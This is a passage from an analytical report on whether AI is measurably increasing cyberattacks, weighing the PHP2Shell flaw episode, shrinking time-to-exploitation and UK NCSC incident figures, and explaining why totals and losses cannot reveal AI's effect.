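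Patching alone can't explain the result. This Week in Security's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) credits early fixes at large hosts with protecting many servers. But much of the internet remained vulnerable, and attackers were sending requests almost everywhere. If their exploits had worked well, they should have broken into many of the unpatched servers.

The flaws were also hard to exploit, and the evidence for this explanation is better. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said that exploitation seemed more complicated than expected. Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote on 26 October that none of the publicly available exploits appeared to work. This difficulty didn't protect anyone from the most capable attackers. One security start-up said it had built an exploit in less than a day, and the head of the security firm Trail of Bits said his company's unreleased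 exploit was good enough to work on ordinary servers.

Attackers with a working exploit might also have used it sparingly. A spy who can break into most websites has good reason not to draw attention to the method. This explains restraint before 21 October better than restraint afterwards, because an exploit loses value every day once a fix is public, which gives its owner a reason to hurry. Other attackers may have had easier ways to break in.

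Finally, some break-ins may have gone unreported. By 26 October, only five days had passed, and victims often take much longer to discover an intruder. Decoys mostly catch attackers who try every address they can find, so someone who picked a few valuable companies might never touch one. As Sanabria points out, the exploits researchers can see online are also a poor guide to what criminals have.

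Missing data can also cause errors in the other direction. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

On 3 December, TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or the industry had overreacted. That question suggests that no mass break-ins had come to light in the previous six weeks. But a lack of break-ins doesn't prove an overreaction, because the alarm persuaded people to install the fixes.

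The case is also a limited test of how much AI helps attackers, because AI's documented role was finding the flaws and developing exploits for researchers who reported them. Without AI, the flaws might have stayed in PHP until someone malicious found them, and nobody can know how many attacks would have followed.

### Is the time to exploitation shrinking?

In 2025, the NCSC wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. In 2026, attackers exploited some flaws within hours of disclosure.

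*Magento PolyShell* (MacDonald, 2026) describes a flaw in online shop software that attackers exploited within hours of its disclosure on 23 March. On 17 July, researchers disclosed a way to take over sites that use WordPress, a popular publishing system. Attack tools were public within hours, and in *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026), the security company Elastic reports that it soon saw matching activity on its customers' systems.

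These cases became well known partly because attackers moved very fast, so they don't show that the typical time has fallen to hours. They also don't show that AI was responsible. The shop flaw let anyone upload a malicious file without logging in, which an attacker could exploit quickly without help from a model.

The measure also depends on what counts as exploitation. For PHP2Shell, the time was minus four days if the first attempt counts, and up to five days if an attack has to succeed, even on a decoy. If it has to succeed against a real victim, there was still no known case as of 26 October. A statistic that mixes these definitions could show a large change even if attackers had done nothing differently.

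### What the totals can't show

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. These figures don't show whether AI was involved, and a single year can't show a trend.

Incident totals also depend heavily on what gets counted. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports another of Horne's figures, 200 attacks in the first five months of 2026. The NCSC found only 80 nationally significant incidents in the year that includes those months, so at least 120 of the attacks can't have been in that category.

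At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing program or remote service, phishing, or misuse of a valid account. This supports the NCSC's view, reported in AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026), that AI is more likely to extend existing methods than to create new ones. The figure doesn't rule out a large role for AI, because a phishing email written by a model would still be counted as phishing.

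Losses are even less useful for detecting a small effect. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations an estimated £14.7 billion a year, according to government research. A 1% increase caused by AI would be £147 million, less than the direct costs of about £196 million that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported from a single attack in 2025. One large attack more or less could therefore hide such an effect or create the appearance of one.

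Changes in reporting can also distort the totals. If the number of attacks stays the same from one year to the next, but victims report 40% of them in the first year and 50% in the second, the recorded number rises by a quarter. New reporting rules or a frightening news story could cause such an increase in reporting.

Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't show which attackers had used AI, because much of AI's help leaves no trace on the victim's machines. Counting only confirmed cases would understate AI's contribution, while counting every unusually fast attack would include some that used only ordinary automation.

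Defenders' use of AI complicates the comparison further. Suppose AI lets attackers make 30% more attempts but also helps defenders reduce the success rate by 30%. Successful attacks would fall by 9%, whereas they would have fallen by 30% if attackers hadn't used AI. An observer who saw only the 9% fall might wrongly conclude that AI had not helped attackers.

The British government is trying to produce that kind of improvement. Martin reports that one government pilot used AI to find hundreds of possible security problems in live systems, and that £60 million will go to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC thinks defenders who invest will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can change them. If they do keep it, some of the harm in today's forecasts may never happen, and incident figures alone won't show whether defences worked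 or the threat was exaggerated.
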